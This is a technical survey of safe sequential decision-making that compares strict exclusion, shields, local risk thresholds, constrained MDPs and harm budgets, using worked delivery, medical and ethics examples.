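Avoiding dead ends can conflict with avoiding harm. Suppose the main road never causes a spill but has a 3% chance of a harmless breakdown that prevents delivery, while the slow shortcut has a 1% chance of a spill. A planner that first maximizes the probability of delivery would take the slow shortcut, which succeeds 99% of the time rather than 97%. A planner that excludes every state that could lead to a spill would take the main road.

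The standard theory of minimising the expected cost of reaching a goal assumes that some policy is certain to reach the goal from every state. Kolobov and colleagues wanted to plan without that assumption. If dead ends exist but the agent can avoid them from its starting point, suitable search algorithms still work, because the estimated cost of a dead end keeps rising until the planner avoids it. If the agent can't be sure of avoiding dead ends, the planner needs a criterion other than expected cost alone.

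One option is to assign failure a finite penalty D. In one example, someone with an expensive concert ticket must choose between a private jet and a cheap flight with a risky connection. Missing the concert costs only the price of the ticket, so the cheap flight is reasonable. In this model, the agent can give up at any point and incur the penalty D. That makes sense for a concert, but with physical harm, the harm from giving up may depend heavily on the agent's state.

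The other option is to treat failure as infinitely bad, as it is for people climbing Everest. Every policy then has an infinite expected cost, so expected cost can't be used to compare policies. Kolobov and colleagues therefore plan in two stages. They first find the highest achievable probability of success and keep only the actions consistent with it. Among these, they minimise the expected cost of the successful attempts.

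They prove that a large enough finite penalty gives the same policies, but they know of no principled way to choose it. With a penalty of D = 4, for example, an action that costs 1 and fails half the time has an expected cost of 1 + 0.5 × 4 = 3. An action that costs 3 and always succeeds has the same expected cost, so the planner may choose either. In tests on 21 problems, a penalty of 500 always led to a policy that was optimal by both criteria, and planning with the penalty was at least ten times faster than planning in two stages.

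### Pruning before optimising

Pereira and colleagues point out that a requirement that something must never happen is easier to plan for than a general constraint on an expected total. Strict exclusion removes the actions that could violate the requirement before maximising reward, which leaves an ordinary MDP. With a general constraint, backward induction may fail, and the best policy may have to choose actions at random.

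The user can also specify a property that must hold in every state before the goal, and the planner prunes states that violate it. A delivery planner could use this to forbid passing through a school zone, even if the delivery ended well.

Related planners prune in other ways. *Reconnaissance and Planning algorithm for constrained MDP* (2019) first looks for the least dangerous policy, then maximises reward using only actions that keep danger within a limit. *Safe POMDP Online Planning via Shielding* (2023) prunes actions when the agent cannot fully observe its state.

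### The classical shield

One component can also do the pruning while another chooses the actions. A **shield** blocks or replaces an agent's unsafe actions, whatever policy the agent follows. Alshiekh, Bloem and colleagues (2017) developed one for reinforcement learning in *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding*. A reinforcement learning agent learns from rewards by trial and error, so without a shield it may have to cause accidents to learn to avoid them.

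The designer provides a simplified model of the environment and a safety rule written in temporal logic, a formal language for stating what must hold at each moment. An algorithm combines them into a game and works backwards to find the states from which the agent can obey the rule for ever, whatever the environment does. Because the rule applies at every step, the shield needs no end states and also works for an agent that runs for ever.

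One of their examples is a 100-litre hot water tank. When the inlet valve is open, between 1 and 2 litres flow in per second, and between 0 and 1 litre flows out. The tank must never overflow or run dry, and the valve must keep each new setting for at least three seconds. The shield forbids opening the valve when the tank holds more than 93 litres, because three seconds of inflow could add 6 litres and fill it. It also keeps the valve open until the level reaches 4 litres, because up to 3 litres could drain in the three seconds after the valve closes. The game used to compute these rules has 602 states.

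The shield can go before the agent, where it provides a list of safe actions to choose from, or after the agent, where it checks the chosen action and replaces it if it is unsafe. A shield placed after the agent works even with a finished policy that was designed without one. If the agent is still learning, the designer can penalize it for the rejected action or give it the reward earned by the replacement. Neither method ensures that the final policy is safe without the shield, so the shield has to stay on after training.

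Alshiekh and colleagues prove that their shield enforces the rule and interferes as little as possible, but both results depend on the simplified model. The model has to include everything the real environment might do, and if something else happens, the guarantee no longer applies. A model that includes too much makes the shield stricter than necessary. If the outflow from the tank never fell below half a litre per second, opening the valve at 94 litres would be safe, but the shield would still block it.

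The simplified model can leave out anything irrelevant to safety. *Shields for Safe Reinforcement Learning* gives the example of a drone's destination. The drone needs it to plan a good route, but the shield can prevent collisions without it. Computing a shield may therefore be feasible even when finding the best plan is not.

### Deciding safety in very large models

Even a linear-time algorithm is too slow when a model has an enormous number of transitions. Schmalz and Jain (2026) tested ways to decide whether a single state is safe in such models. Their models have no transition probabilities, but strict exclusion depends only on which outcomes are possible.

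The problem comes from *Policy Safety Testing in Non-Deterministic Planning* (Jain, Sherbakov and colleagues, 2025), which presents a method for testing learned policies. The method searches for runs in which a policy fails, then looks for the decision responsible. The paper defines a **fault** as a decision that could take the agent from a safe state to an unsafe one. Strict exclusion forbids exactly these decisions. If a car turns a corner and later accelerates into a wall, the fault is the acceleration, provided the car could still have avoided the wall until then. If an object hits the car and no policy could have ruled this out, there is no fault.

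Schmalz and Jain compare three approaches. TarjanSafe, which Jain and colleagues introduced, searches forwards from the state being checked, backs up when an action proves unsafe, and recognises loops that never lead to failure. Prop-U is the linear-time backward method described above. The new algorithm, iPI, starts with a candidate policy and follows it forwards. When it finds a state where every action could lead to a known unsafe state, it marks that state as unsafe and changes the policy to avoid it. It repeats this until the policy proves safe or the state being checked proves unsafe.

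The table shows how the running times grow in a model with n states, m actions counted over all states, and at most b outcomes per action. The best-case times are for models where a safe policy exists.

| Algorithm | Best case | Worst case |
|---|---|---|
| TarjanSafe | States visited by the smallest safe policy | Exponential in m |
| Prop-U | Number of fail states | b × m |
| iPI | States visited by the smallest safe policy | b × m × n |

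TarjanSafe's worst case occurs when many paths lead through the same few states, because it may explore each path separately. In the study's example, a model with 40 layers has 82 states but about a trillion paths.

The benchmarks included stacking blocks, transporting packages, following a car and balancing a pendulum. Schmalz and Jain added a version of the game *Flappy Bird*, in which a bird must avoid obstacles on an endlessly repeating course. Each run had a limit of 12 GB of memory and 15 minutes. iPI solved almost all the problems within one second, including some with 80 variables that could take values up to about 70. TarjanSafe performed about as well overall, but on safe states in *Flappy Bird* its running time grew exponentially faster than iPI's.

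Although Prop-U has the best worst-case complexity, it ran out of memory while listing the fail states, before it had taken any steps backwards. A version that represented sets of states compactly got only a few steps further. The forward methods succeeded because they can prove a state safe by finding one safe policy, which may visit only a tiny part of the model.

However, finding one safe policy doesn't identify the whole safe region. A planner can't use that policy alone to find the safe plan with the highest reward, and a shield based only on it would block many harmless actions. A shield could instead run iPI on each possible outcome of an action when the agent proposes it. Checks that take up to a second might be fast enough for choosing between roads, but not for steering.

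## Passing back the least achievable harm instead of a ban

Under strict exclusion, a planner passes back only whether an unsafe end is possible. It can instead pass back the smallest expected harm it can still achieve.

This number is the **least harm-to-go**, m(s). Three rules define it:

- For an end state e, m(e) = h(e).
- For an action a in state s, q(s, a) = Σ P(s′ | s, a) · m(s′), the average of m over the possible next states.
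- For any other state s, m(s) = the minimum of q(s, a) over the available actions.

The calculation is backward induction with harm in place of reward and a minimum in place of the maximum. The planner then allows action a in state s if q(s, a) ≤ τ, and maximizes expected reward over the allowed actions. This rule is local because it tests each action without considering what the agent did before.

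In the delivery example, with τ = 1, the rule gives these results:

| State | Action | q(s, a) | Allowed? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shortcut | Drive fast | 1.196 | No |
| Shortcut | Drive slowly | 0.698 | Yes |
| Start | Take the shortcut | 0.698 | Yes |
| Start | Take the main road | 0.1 | Yes |

The planner therefore takes the shortcut and drives slowly, which earns 9.9 instead of the 6 available under strict exclusion.

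The threshold now applies to an average over end states, so the agent may finish in a spill with a harm of 50 if this is unlikely enough. An advantage is that the result no longer depends on how finely the modeller divides the end states. Splitting an end state into "disaster" and "no disaster" leaves the average unchanged, and adding a one-in-a-million accident to the model barely changes it.

If every plan finishes, the local rule is never stricter than strict exclusion. From any state in the safe region, the agent can guarantee reaching an end state with h(e) ≤ τ, so m(s) ≤ τ there. An action that leads only to such states therefore has q ≤ τ and passes the test.

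An allowed action can still lead to a state where no action is allowed. Suppose a hill road has a 10% chance of overheating the brakes, after which even the best driving has an expected harm of 6. Otherwise the expected harm is 0.2. The hill road has q = 0.1 × 6 + 0.9 × 0.2 = 0.78, so the rule allows it. If the brakes overheat, every action has a q of at least 6, so the rule allows none of them and the planner needs a fallback, such as taking the action with the smallest q.

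### How small risks accumulate

The value q(s, a) is calculated on the assumption that the agent will behave as safely as possible after taking action a, but an agent that maximises reward has no reason to behave that way.

Suppose an agent makes ten decisions in a row, each between a safe action and a risky one. The risky action has a 1% chance of causing an accident that does 50 harm and ends the plan. If there is no accident, the agent could act safely from then on and cause no harm, so the risky action has q = 0.01 × 50 + 0.99 × 0 = 0.5. With τ = 1, the rule allows it every time.

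If the risky action also earns enough extra reward, the planner chooses it all ten times. The chance of avoiding an accident is then 0.99¹⁰, or about 90.4%, so the plan's expected harm is 50(1 − 0.99¹⁰), or about 4.78, nearly five times the threshold. With a hundred such decisions, it would be about 31.7.

To see where the harm comes from, consider the difference q(s, a) − m(s). This is the extra expected harm the agent accepts by taking action a instead of the safest action. For any policy that is certain to finish,

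expected harm = m(s₀) + the expected sum of q(s, a) − m(s) over all the decisions made,

where s₀ is the start. The formula holds because q(s, a) is the expected value of m at the next state, so the intermediate terms cancel and only the harm at the end state remains. In the example, m(s₀) is 0 and each decision adds 0.5, but the agent reaches later decisions only if it has not yet had an accident. The sum is 0.5 × (1 + 0.99 + … + 0.99⁹), which is again 4.78.

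If m(s₀) ≤ τ and the agent uses the safest action as its fallback, each decision can add at most τ, so a plan with n decisions has an expected harm of at most nτ. Plans can come close to this limit. If each risky action has a one-in-a-million chance of a harm of one million, its q is 1, and ten of them together have an expected harm of almost 10. The local rule therefore sets no single limit for plans of all lengths. A harm budget can set one by tracking the extra harm already accepted.

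In an example from Heck and colleagues, an agent faces three successive 10% risks of failure and can avoid the first two but not the last. Taking either avoidable risk and then acting safely gives a failure probability of 0.1 + 0.9 × 0.1 = 19%. A local rule with a 20% limit would allow each of them, but an agent that takes both fails with probability 27.1%. So whether the agent may take the second risk must depend on whether it took the first.

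Researchers still use local rules, partly because they are much easier to compute. *Robust Probabilistic Shielding for Safe Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2026) calls an action safe if the probability of violating the specification is at most θ, assuming the best actions afterwards. It states that the test ignores past risk. *Adaptive Probabilistic Shielding by Learning MDPs for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) also ignores accumulated risk, to keep the computation tractable. It warns that the agent may reach a state where the guarantee does not hold. In such a state, its shield allows only actions nearly as safe as the safest one available.

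### Comparing each action with the safest one

A shield can avoid running out of allowed actions by using a relative threshold. Jansen, Könighofer and colleagues (2018), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Probabilistic Shields*, compute the smallest probability of reaching an unsafe state after each action. Their shield allows an action if

δ × (its probability) ≤ the probability for the safest action,

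where δ is a number between 0 and 1. With δ = 1 only the safest actions remain, and with δ = 0 the shield blocks nothing. With δ = 0.5, an action may be up to twice as dangerous as the safest one.

Jansen and colleagues prove that this shield never leaves the agent without an action and never raises the smallest failure probability that the agent can achieve from any state. Both results hold because the shield always allows the safest action. Neither result limits the failure probability of an agent that chooses other allowed actions, and they acknowledge that a series of bad choices may violate the safety requirement with high probability.

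The relative test can also be too strict or too lenient at a single decision. In the delivery example, the main road has no chance of a spill, so the shield blocks the shortcut for every δ above zero, however small the shortcut's risk. But if the safest action in some state has a 40% chance of disaster, a shield with δ = 0.6 allows an action with a 60% chance.

Heck and colleagues found both kinds of failure in experiments. In all their test problems the agent could avoid failure completely, so the relative shield allowed no risk. They also tested a version that limits the difference between the two probabilities instead of their ratio. In one problem, a device had to serve as many requests as possible before its battery ran out. A reward-seeking agent failed 47.9% of the time without a shield. The difference-based shield allowed every action the agent chose, so the failure rate did not change,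 even though the tested limits were 1%, 5% and 20%.

A shield without a guarantee can still help. Jansen and colleagues tested one on the arcade game *Pac-Man*, in which the player collects dots in a maze while avoiding ghosts. In a small maze with one ghost, the shield raised the share of games won during training from 4% to 84%. In a larger maze with three ghosts, the share rose only from 1% to 7%, and with four ghosts the agent never won, though its average score improved. The shield looked only ten steps ahead, too few to keep several ghosts from surrounding the player.

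In a warehouse simulation, the learning agent drove a forklift and had to avoid other forklifts in narrow corridors. Shielding its decisions at the eight crossings nearest the exit raised its success rate from 16% to 71%.

Leaving the dots out of the safety model reduced the number of states for one maze from about 10⁵⁰ to 10¹². Even so, computing the shield for the largest maze took about six hours on a single processor core.

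### Assuming a different future

Harm accumulates because the test assumes a safer future than the agent will choose. One remedy is to assume the worst future instead. Jansen and colleagues consider a shield that allows an action only if its failure probability stays within a fixed limit whatever the agent does afterwards. This gives a guarantee, but they warn that the shield may be too restrictive or leave the agent no allowed action.

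In the ten-decision example, an agent that acts safely at the first decision could still take the risky action at the other nine, with an expected harm of about 4.3. This exceeds the threshold of 1, so the test blocks the safe action as well as the risky one.

*Reconnaissance and Planning algorithm for constrained MDP* defines a **threat function**, the expected total danger if the agent takes a given action and then follows a fixed baseline policy. The total may discount later danger, multiplying it by β for each step of delay. The agent may take any action whose threat is at most x. If a state has no such action, the agent must take the action with the least threat.

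The agent will not actually follow the baseline, and the paper proves a limit on how much this can matter. If the baseline's own threat at the start is at most x, any policy that follows the rule has a total expected danger of at most

x · (1 + β + β² + … + β^(T−1)),

where T is the number of steps. The limit is lower for a policy that rarely departs from the baseline. To keep the whole plan within a limit c, the designer can therefore set x to c divided by the sum in brackets.

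With no discounting, the sum is T, so each action may use at most 1/T of the limit. This guarantees safety but also rules out many safe plans. In the ten-decision example, a limit of 1 on the whole plan gives x = 0.1, and the rule blocks every risky action, even though the agent could take two of them with a total expected harm of 0.995.

Without discounting, x approaches zero for very long plans. Discounting prevents this. With β = 0.9, x never falls below a tenth of c, but harm fifty steps later counts for only about half a per cent of its actual size. Discounting future harm this heavily may suit a financial cost, but it would be hard to justify for an injury.

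The designer has to compute the threat function only once and can then use it with any reward. In one test, an agent using the method had to leave a room without hitting eight randomly moving obstacles. It never crashed, while a planner that searched three steps ahead crashed in 20% of runs. With fifteen obstacles, the crash rates were 2% and 45%. The theorem did not guarantee these results, because the baseline in these tests steered at random and was not necessarily safe, and a neural network only approximated its threat.

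A planner could also evaluate each action using the policy the agent will follow. If that policy's expected harm from the start is at most τ, the whole plan meets the limit. This is difficult because the allowed actions depend on the policy, which itself depends on the allowed actions.

Lee, Sedwards and Czarnecki (2022) show in *Recursive Constraints to Prevent Instability in Constrained Reinforcement Learning* that this circularity can keep a planner from ever settling on a policy. They want a deterministic policy that keeps the probability of failure within a limit from every state where this is possible, and takes the least dangerous action in all other states.

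In their example, an agent can go left towards failure or right towards a goal. It moves in the chosen direction 70% of the time and in the opposite direction otherwise. From the position next to the goal, it has a 30% chance of reaching the goal and a 70% chance of returning to where it started. Going left looks attractive because every step has a cost and going left ends the process sooner.

The limit on the probability of failure is 85%. Always going right fails 59% of the time. Going left once and then always right fails 82% of the time, so going left appears to be allowed. The planner therefore switches to always going left, which fails 89% of the time and breaks the limit. It switches back to always going right, finds again that going left once would be acceptable, and repeats the cycle forever.

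Lee and colleagues stop the cycle by keeping a record of failed tests. Once going left has failed, it stays forbidden, and the planner settles on going right. In their full algorithm, an action has to pass the test for every planning horizon up to a chosen maximum. The set of allowed actions can then only shrink as the horizon grows, so it must eventually stop changing. However, an action may remain forbidden even if a later change in the policy would make it safe.

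In a follow-up, *Uniformly constrained reinforcement learning*, Lee, Sedwards and Czarnecki (2023) define a stable planning rule and prove that it meets some of their requirements. Its policies are more cautious than those of their earlier method. They also propose a less cautious heuristic variant that is stable on the example above. All these methods build a policy for the agent, so they can't serve as a filter for an agent whose policy is unknown.

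### Keeping a good future available

Berdoz and Wattenhofer want to filter an unknown policy that makes decisions for a society. They measure social welfare in each state and sum it over time, discounting later periods by a factor γ. They call a policy safe if, after any action it might take, the best possible continuation has an expected total welfare of at least ω. This is the local rule with welfare in place of harm.

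The definition requires that a good future remain available, but not that the agent choose it. Suppose an agent can make welfare either 10 or 0 each year, and its choice has no effect on later years. With γ = 0.9, the best continuation is always worth 10 / (1 − 0.9) = 100. If ω = 80, the agent can therefore choose 0 every year and be safe by the definition, even though total welfare is then zero.

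Their main safety result is a filter that can make any policy meet this definition. The filter estimates the total welfare after each action, including welfare in the coming period, and removes actions whose estimate is below γω + U_max + α, where U_max is the highest possible welfare in one period. Adding U_max ensures that an action can't pass merely because of a large immediate benefit. The margin α allows for errors in the model and in the welfare estimates. They prove that the remaining actions meet the definition with probability at least 1 − δ, for a chosen error rate δ.

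If no action passes, the policy stops operating. Berdoz and Wattenhofer say that, with high probability, the society is then not in a destructive state, one from which even the best policy can't achieve ω. Their definition doesn't ensure this, because it limits only an average. If ω = 80, an action that leads with equal probability to a future worth 200 or one worth 0 passes because its average is 100, but half of the time it leads to a destructive state. The agent may then stop just when the society most needs a good decision.

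### Learning danger from medical records

All these methods need a model or a simulator. Doctors can't try out dangerous treatments to build one, but a learning algorithm can estimate the least harm-to-go from records of past patients. Researchers developed such a method in 2021 for patients with sepsis in intensive care.

The algorithm assigns −1 to death and 0 to recovery. It passes these values back through the recorded treatments without discounting, assuming the best available treatment at each later step. The resulting value of treatment a for a patient in state s is Q(s, a), and −Q(s, a) is the lowest probability of death that later treatment can achieve. This equals q(s, a) when death has a harm of 1. If every treatment has a value of −1, the patient is in a medical dead end and will die whatever the doctors do.

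The system had three neural networks. One summarised a patient's history as a state, one estimated the risk of death, and one estimated the chance of recovery as a check. The system advised against a treatment if both estimates crossed their warning thresholds, and raised a red flag if it advised against every treatment.

They also tried the method on a small grid where they knew the dead ends. A threshold of −0.7 on the risk value separated most dead ends from other states, with some errors because they had stopped training early. A threshold of −0.2 could give an earlier warning, while there might still be time to act.

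The guarantee limits how often a policy chooses a dangerous treatment. The policy may choose treatment a in state s with probability at most 1 + Q(s, a). If the treatment has at least a probability λ of causing immediate death or leading to a dead end, then Q(s, a) ≤ −λ, so the policy chooses it with probability at most 1 − λ. Neural networks may overestimate Q, in which case the proof no longer applies.

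Even with perfect estimates, this too limits only single decisions. A treatment with a 50% chance of leading to a dead end may be chosen half the time, which gives a 25% chance per decision of entering one. If the patient's condition otherwise stays the same, the chance of entering a dead end within ten decisions is 1 − 0.75¹⁰, or about 94%.

### The same problem in ethics

Moral rules with a risk threshold have the same difficulty. Jackson and Smith (2006), in *Absolutist Moral Theories and Uncertainty*, discuss theories on which some acts, such as intentionally killing an innocent person, are wrong whatever good they would do. They ask what these theories require of someone who isn't sure whether a person is innocent.

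In their example, a skier is about to set off an avalanche that will kill ten people, and the only way to prevent it is to shoot the skier. An absolutist might permit this if the skier means to kill the ten, but not if the skier is innocent. A rule against shooting whenever there is any chance of innocence would be the moral equivalent of strict exclusion, and it would almost never permit shooting, because certainty is rare. The absolutist can instead permit shooting when the probability of innocence is below some threshold.

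Now suppose two skiers on different slopes each threaten a different group of ten people. The threshold is 5%, and each skier has an independent 4% chance of being innocent. The theory permits shooting either one but forbids shooting both, because the chance that at least one is innocent is 1 − 0.96² = 7.84%. Yet shooting both involves nothing more than shooting each. The conflict is worse if saving ten people is a duty whenever it is permissible, because one must then shoot the first skier and must shoot the second, but must not shoot both.

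An absolutist can reply that the duty not to kill is owed to each person separately. Neither skier has more than a 4% chance of being wrongly killed, and shooting one does no further wrong to the other, so on this view there is no reason to add the probabilities. But the theory would then also permit shooting a hundred such skiers, with a 98% chance of killing at least one innocent person.

Whether this reply helps a planner depends on who bears the risks. If each of the ten risky actions in the earlier example endangers a different village, no village has an expected harm above 0.5. But if they all endanger the same village, its expected harm is 4.78, and considering people separately does not justify that harm.

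Another reply is to apply the threshold to a whole course of action. This forbids shooting both skiers, but it requires a way to decide which acts belong together. If a course of action is a whole lifetime, the small risks of ordinary driving could add up to the threshold and make even a necessary journey wrong. Applying the threshold this way also means that someone who has already shot one skier may not shoot the second, while a bystander with the same evidence may. A delivery plan has a clearer start and end, but a company that makes thousands of deliveries raises a similar question. A limit of 1 on each delivery allows a total expected harm of 1,000 over a thousand deliveries.

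One could also accept that permissible acts need not be permissible together, just as someone with £10 may spend it on lunch or on a taxi but not on both. But buying lunch uses up the money for the taxi, whereas shooting the first skier doesn't change the 4% chance that the second is innocent. A threshold on single acts therefore still permits the second shot. To forbid it, the rule would have to take the first shot into account, which again means judging a course of action.

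Weighing expected benefits against expected harms, instead of using a threshold, removes the conflict. If the skiers' cases are independent and shooting each one does more good than harm in expectation, so does shooting both. But a large enough benefit could then justify killing someone who is certainly innocent, which is what the absolutist wanted to rule out. A planner that subtracts a penalty for expected harm from its reward faces the same trade-off.

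## Limiting the expected harm of a whole plan

A limit on single decisions lets small risks add up over a long plan. The alternative is to limit the expected harm of the whole plan. An MDP with such a limit is a **constrained MDP**. The planner maximises expected reward among the policies whose total expected harm is at most the limit τ. A policy may risk any end state, even a spill, as long as its average harm over all end states stays within the limit.

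### The linear program

Ordinary backward induction can't solve this problem, because the best action in one state now depends on how much harm the plan risks in others. Planners instead calculate how often the agent should take each action. Let x(s, a) be the expected number of times the agent takes action a in state s over the whole plan. The probability of finishing in end state e is then

y(e) = Σ P(e | z, a) · x(z, a),

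where the sum runs over all states z and actions a. The planner chooses the numbers x(s, a) to maximise Σ y(e) · R(e), under three conditions:

- No x(s, a) is negative.
- The agent leaves each state as often as it enters it. For every state s that is not an end state, Σ x(s, a) over the actions in s equals Σ P(s | z, a) · x(z, a), plus 1 if s is the start.
- The plan's expected harm, Σ y(e) · h(e), is at most τ.

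The objective and the conditions only add up multiples of the unknowns, so this is a linear program, which existing software can solve efficiently. To recover the policy, the planner divides x(s, a) by the total for state s, which gives the probability of taking action a there. The lecture notes *Linear programming formulation* give a version with discounted costs at every step and recommend a 1999 book by Altman for the full theory. For undiscounted totals, *Expected total cost criterion for Markov decision processes under constraints* proves that the linear program and the constrained problem have the same optimal value. It also proves that the agent needs no memory if it can choose actions at random.

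In the delivery example, let p, f and g be the probabilities of taking the main road, the fast shortcut and the slow shortcut. The planner maximises 6p + 13.72f + 9.9g, subject to p + f + g = 1 and 0.1p + 1.196f + 0.698g ≤ 1. The solution is to take the fast shortcut with probability 0.9 / 1.096, or about 0.82, and the main road otherwise. This plan has an expected harm of exactly 1 and an expected reward of 12.34, compared with 9.9 for the slow shortcut.

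*Constrained Discounted Dynamic Programming* proves, for discounted rewards, that a problem with M limits has an optimal policy that uses at most M more actions than a deterministic policy. With a single harm limit, the agent therefore has to randomise in at most one state, between two actions. The delivery agent randomises only at the start. It could also pick one complete deterministic plan at random before setting off. *Constrained Markov decision processes with total cost criteria* studies both this approach and policies that randomise along the way.

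The solution also shows how much reward a looser harm limit would add. Raising the limit from 1 to 1.1 would raise the expected reward by about 0.70, or 7.04 per unit of harm. If the agent instead subtracted a penalty of 7.04 per unit of harm from its reward, the main road and the fast shortcut would score the same. Wisniewski and Bujorianu (2021), in *Safe Dynamic Programming*, prove for a similar problem, with a limit on the probability of reaching forbidden states, that the right penalty gives the same optimal value as the limit. But at a penalty of 7.04, every mixture of the two plans also scores the same, so the penalty alone doesn't determine how often the agent should take each road.

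A limit on expected harm also lets a planner deliberately cause severe harm, as long as it does so rarely. Suppose that dumping the load deliberately causes a harm of 50 and earns a reward of 400. The best policy would dump the load on about 1.8% of trips and take the main road on the others, for an expected reward of 13.1 and an expected harm of exactly 1. The local rule would forbid this, because dumping has q = 50. A designer can impose both rules, but the local rule also forbids driving fast, which leaves the slow shortcut, with a reward of 9.9.

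### Inconsistency over time

The delivery agent picks its plan at random before it sets off. If it picks the fast shortcut, its plan has an expected harm of 1.196, which is above the limit.

This conflicts with Bellman's principle of optimality, under which the rest of an optimal policy must be optimal from whatever state the agent reaches. *On constrained Markov decision processes* (Haviv, 1996) shows that a constrained MDP may have only one optimal policy and that this policy may violate the principle. The result concerns limits on how often the agent takes each action in the long run, in models where a policy may lead into separate groups of states. The delivery example has the same difficulty on a small scale. A planner that started afresh at the shortcut, with a limit of 1, would drive fast with probability 0.61 and slowly otherwise, rather than always driving fast, and would earn 12.22.

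An agent that keeps replanning can therefore do worse than one that sticks to its plan. If the agent chooses randomly between the roads at the start and then replans at the shortcut, its expected reward falls to 11.10 and its expected harm to 0.84. A planner that foresees this replanning would always take the shortcut and randomise only over speed. Its expected reward would be 12.22, only 0.12 less than that of the agent that sticks to its plan.

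Replanning before departure is more dangerous. If the draw selects the main road, the plan's expected harm is only 0.1, so a planner that starts again with a limit of 1 would draw again. Allowing one redraw raises the probability of taking the fast shortcut to 97% and the expected harm to 1.16, which is above the limit. An agent that can redraw any number of times will always end up on the fast shortcut, so the limit holds only if the agent must keep its first draw.

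Whether the inconsistency is a defect depends on the purpose of the limit. If a company sends out a thousand vehicles, the policy amounts to sending about 821 by the fast shortcut and the rest by the main road. The total expected harm is 1,000, exactly what the limit allows. Only people who live beside the shortcut have a reason to object that some vehicles carry more of that harm than others, because the main-road trips do not compensate them.

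A limit above zero also cannot guarantee that expected harm stays below τ at every later moment, because after a spill it is 50, whatever the plan was. But a spill is bad luck, whereas the agent at the shortcut can still drive slowly and is about to choose not to. The randomised policy satisfies the limit if the limit is meant to cap the harm that a system causes on average, but breaks it on 82% of trips if it means that nobody should knowingly take an action with an expected harm above 1.

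One way to remove the inconsistency is to require every run to respect the limit, not just the average over runs. *On constrained Markov decision processes* points out that such "sample-path" constraints avoid the problem. In *Multichain Markov decision processes with a sample path constraint* (1991), for example, the long-run average cost must stay within the limit with probability one. That can be a mild requirement when a process runs forever, because good and bad luck even out. But a delivery happens only once, so if h(e) must be at most τ in every run, the agent can never risk a spill. The planner must then return to strict exclusion, with a reward of 6.

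The other way is to let the limit change as the plan unfolds. *On Bellman's principle with inequality constraints* (Chong, Miller and Adaska, 2012) shows that a form of Bellman's principle holds in Haviv's example if the constraint changes at the states the agent can reach. In the delivery example, the limit would be 1.196 at the shortcut and 0.1 after taking the main road. Driving fast is optimal under the limit of 1.196, and the average of the two limits, weighted by the probabilities of the draw, is exactly 1.

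### Harm budgets

A **harm budget** turns this idea into a planning method. The planner adds the remaining budget b to the state, so the agent is no longer just at s but at (s, b). It begins at the start with a budget of τ. At each step the agent chooses an action a and also a budget b(s′) for every possible next state s′, under two conditions:

1. The new budgets average no more than the old one: Σ P(s′ | s, a) · b(s′) ≤ b.
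2. Each new budget covers the least harm-to-go: b(s′) ≥ m(s′).

If every plan finishes, the expected harm from (s, b) is at most b. At an end state, this follows from the second condition, because m(e) = h(e). At any earlier state, if the claim holds for all possible next states, the expected harm is at most the average of their budgets, which the first condition keeps at or below b. The claim therefore holds at the start, so the whole plan's expected harm is at most τ. The agent also never runs out of permitted actions, because it can always take the safest action and give each next state a budget of exactly m(s′).

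Under the local rule, an agent whose brakes overheated on the hill road had no permitted action. With an expected-harm budget of 1 for the whole plan, the agent must reserve part of the budget for that case. The brakes overheat with a probability of 10%, and the expected harm is then at least 6, so the agent reserves 0.1 × 6 = 0.6. The remaining 0.4 gives the state with cool brakes a budget of 0.4 / 0.9, or about 0.44. The agent needs only 0.2 there and can use the rest to drive faster. If the brakes overheat, its budget is 6, so it must drive as safely as it can.

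When the agent randomises, the first condition applies to the average over its possible actions. The delivery agent can then give the shortcut a budget of 1.196 and late delivery a budget of 0.1. The shortcut's budget records the higher expected harm that the plan has allowed for there, but doesn't prevent it. An agent that replans with this budget, instead of a new limit of 1, keeps to its original plan.

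An early version of the idea appears in *Dynamic programming in constrained Markov decision processes* (Piunovskiy, 2006), which turns a problem where losses must stay within a limit with certainty into an ordinary MDP. Several later methods add the cost incurred so far to the state. This helps little with rare accidents, because the recorded cost stays at zero until the accident happens.

Hamel-De le Court, Belardinelli and Goodall (2025), in *Probabilistic Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning*, developed the version in which the agent divides a remaining budget among the next states. Their budget is a probability of ever reaching an unsafe state, and it must not exceed a limit p. Before training, they calculate the smallest such probability for every state. Value iteration, the usual method, approaches the true values from below, so stopping it early could make a state look safer than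 it is. They instead use an algorithm that gives upper bounds within a chosen margin of error.

Any policy based only on the current state and budget provably stays within the limit, including the unfinished policies an agent tries during training. If the calculated probabilities are exact, the best policy in the enlarged problem is also the best of all safe policies. If they are upper bounds, its reward approaches that of the best safe policy as the bounds become tighter, as long as some policy has a risk strictly below p.

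The experiments used PPO, a standard learning algorithm, to train agents in six environments. In one, the agent had to cross a 20 × 20 grid to reach a goal beyond a field of lava. Each step had a 4% chance of going in a different, random direction, and the probability of falling into the lava had to stay below 1%. In another, a version of *Pac-Man* with one ghost, the safety calculation covered more than 100,000 states even with the coins left out.

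The shielded agents stayed within their limits throughout training. In the four grid environments other than *Pac-Man*, they reached an expected reward at or near the maximum of 1. They learned somewhat more slowly than unshielded agents, and much more slowly on the lava grids, where an unshielded agent quickly learned to head straight for the goal. Two established methods for constrained learning, one of which adjusts a penalty automatically, learned to respect the limits but earned much less reward.

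The tight limits may have put those two methods at a disadvantage. When Hamel-De le Court and colleagues raised the limit to 50%, one method found the optimal policy in two environments, though much more slowly than the shielded agent. The other, the penalty method, didn't converge in either environment. In several other environments, neither method converged within a million steps. These extra results are averages over only three runs.

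The method requires a correct model of everything relevant to safety, and the budgets make the planning problem larger. The agent must also decide how to divide its budget. A designer can train a new agent to do this, but can't simply attach the shield to an agent that is already trained and proposes only actions.

### Passing down a target instead of a limit

Aspiration-based agent designs pass a number down the plan in much the same way. They are meant to avoid maximising an objective, so the agent aims for an expected total exactly equal to a target. It first calculates the smallest and largest expected totals it could achieve from each state and action. When it acts, it finds where its target lies between these two values and gives the next state a target at the same relative position in that state's own range.

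Suppose an agent has to buy 2.5 apples on average. If it takes the bus, it has a two-thirds chance of reaching the market before it closes, and there it can buy three or six apples. Taking the bus can therefore yield between 2 and 4 apples on average, and 2.5 is a quarter of the way up that range. If the agent reaches the market, its new target is a quarter of the way from 3 to 6, which is 3.75. It meets this target by buying three apples with probability 0.75 and six with probability 0.25. Since it arrives two-thirds of the time, the overall average is 2.5.

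The same formula could divide a harm budget without any learning. It always meets both budget conditions, because the new targets average exactly the old one and never fall below the achievable minimum. But it ignores reward, whereas an agent that divides its own budget can allocate more of it where that gains the most reward. An exact target is also the wrong kind of goal for harm, because an agent that had to reach an expected harm of exactly 1 would have to seek out risks whenever its task was safer than that.

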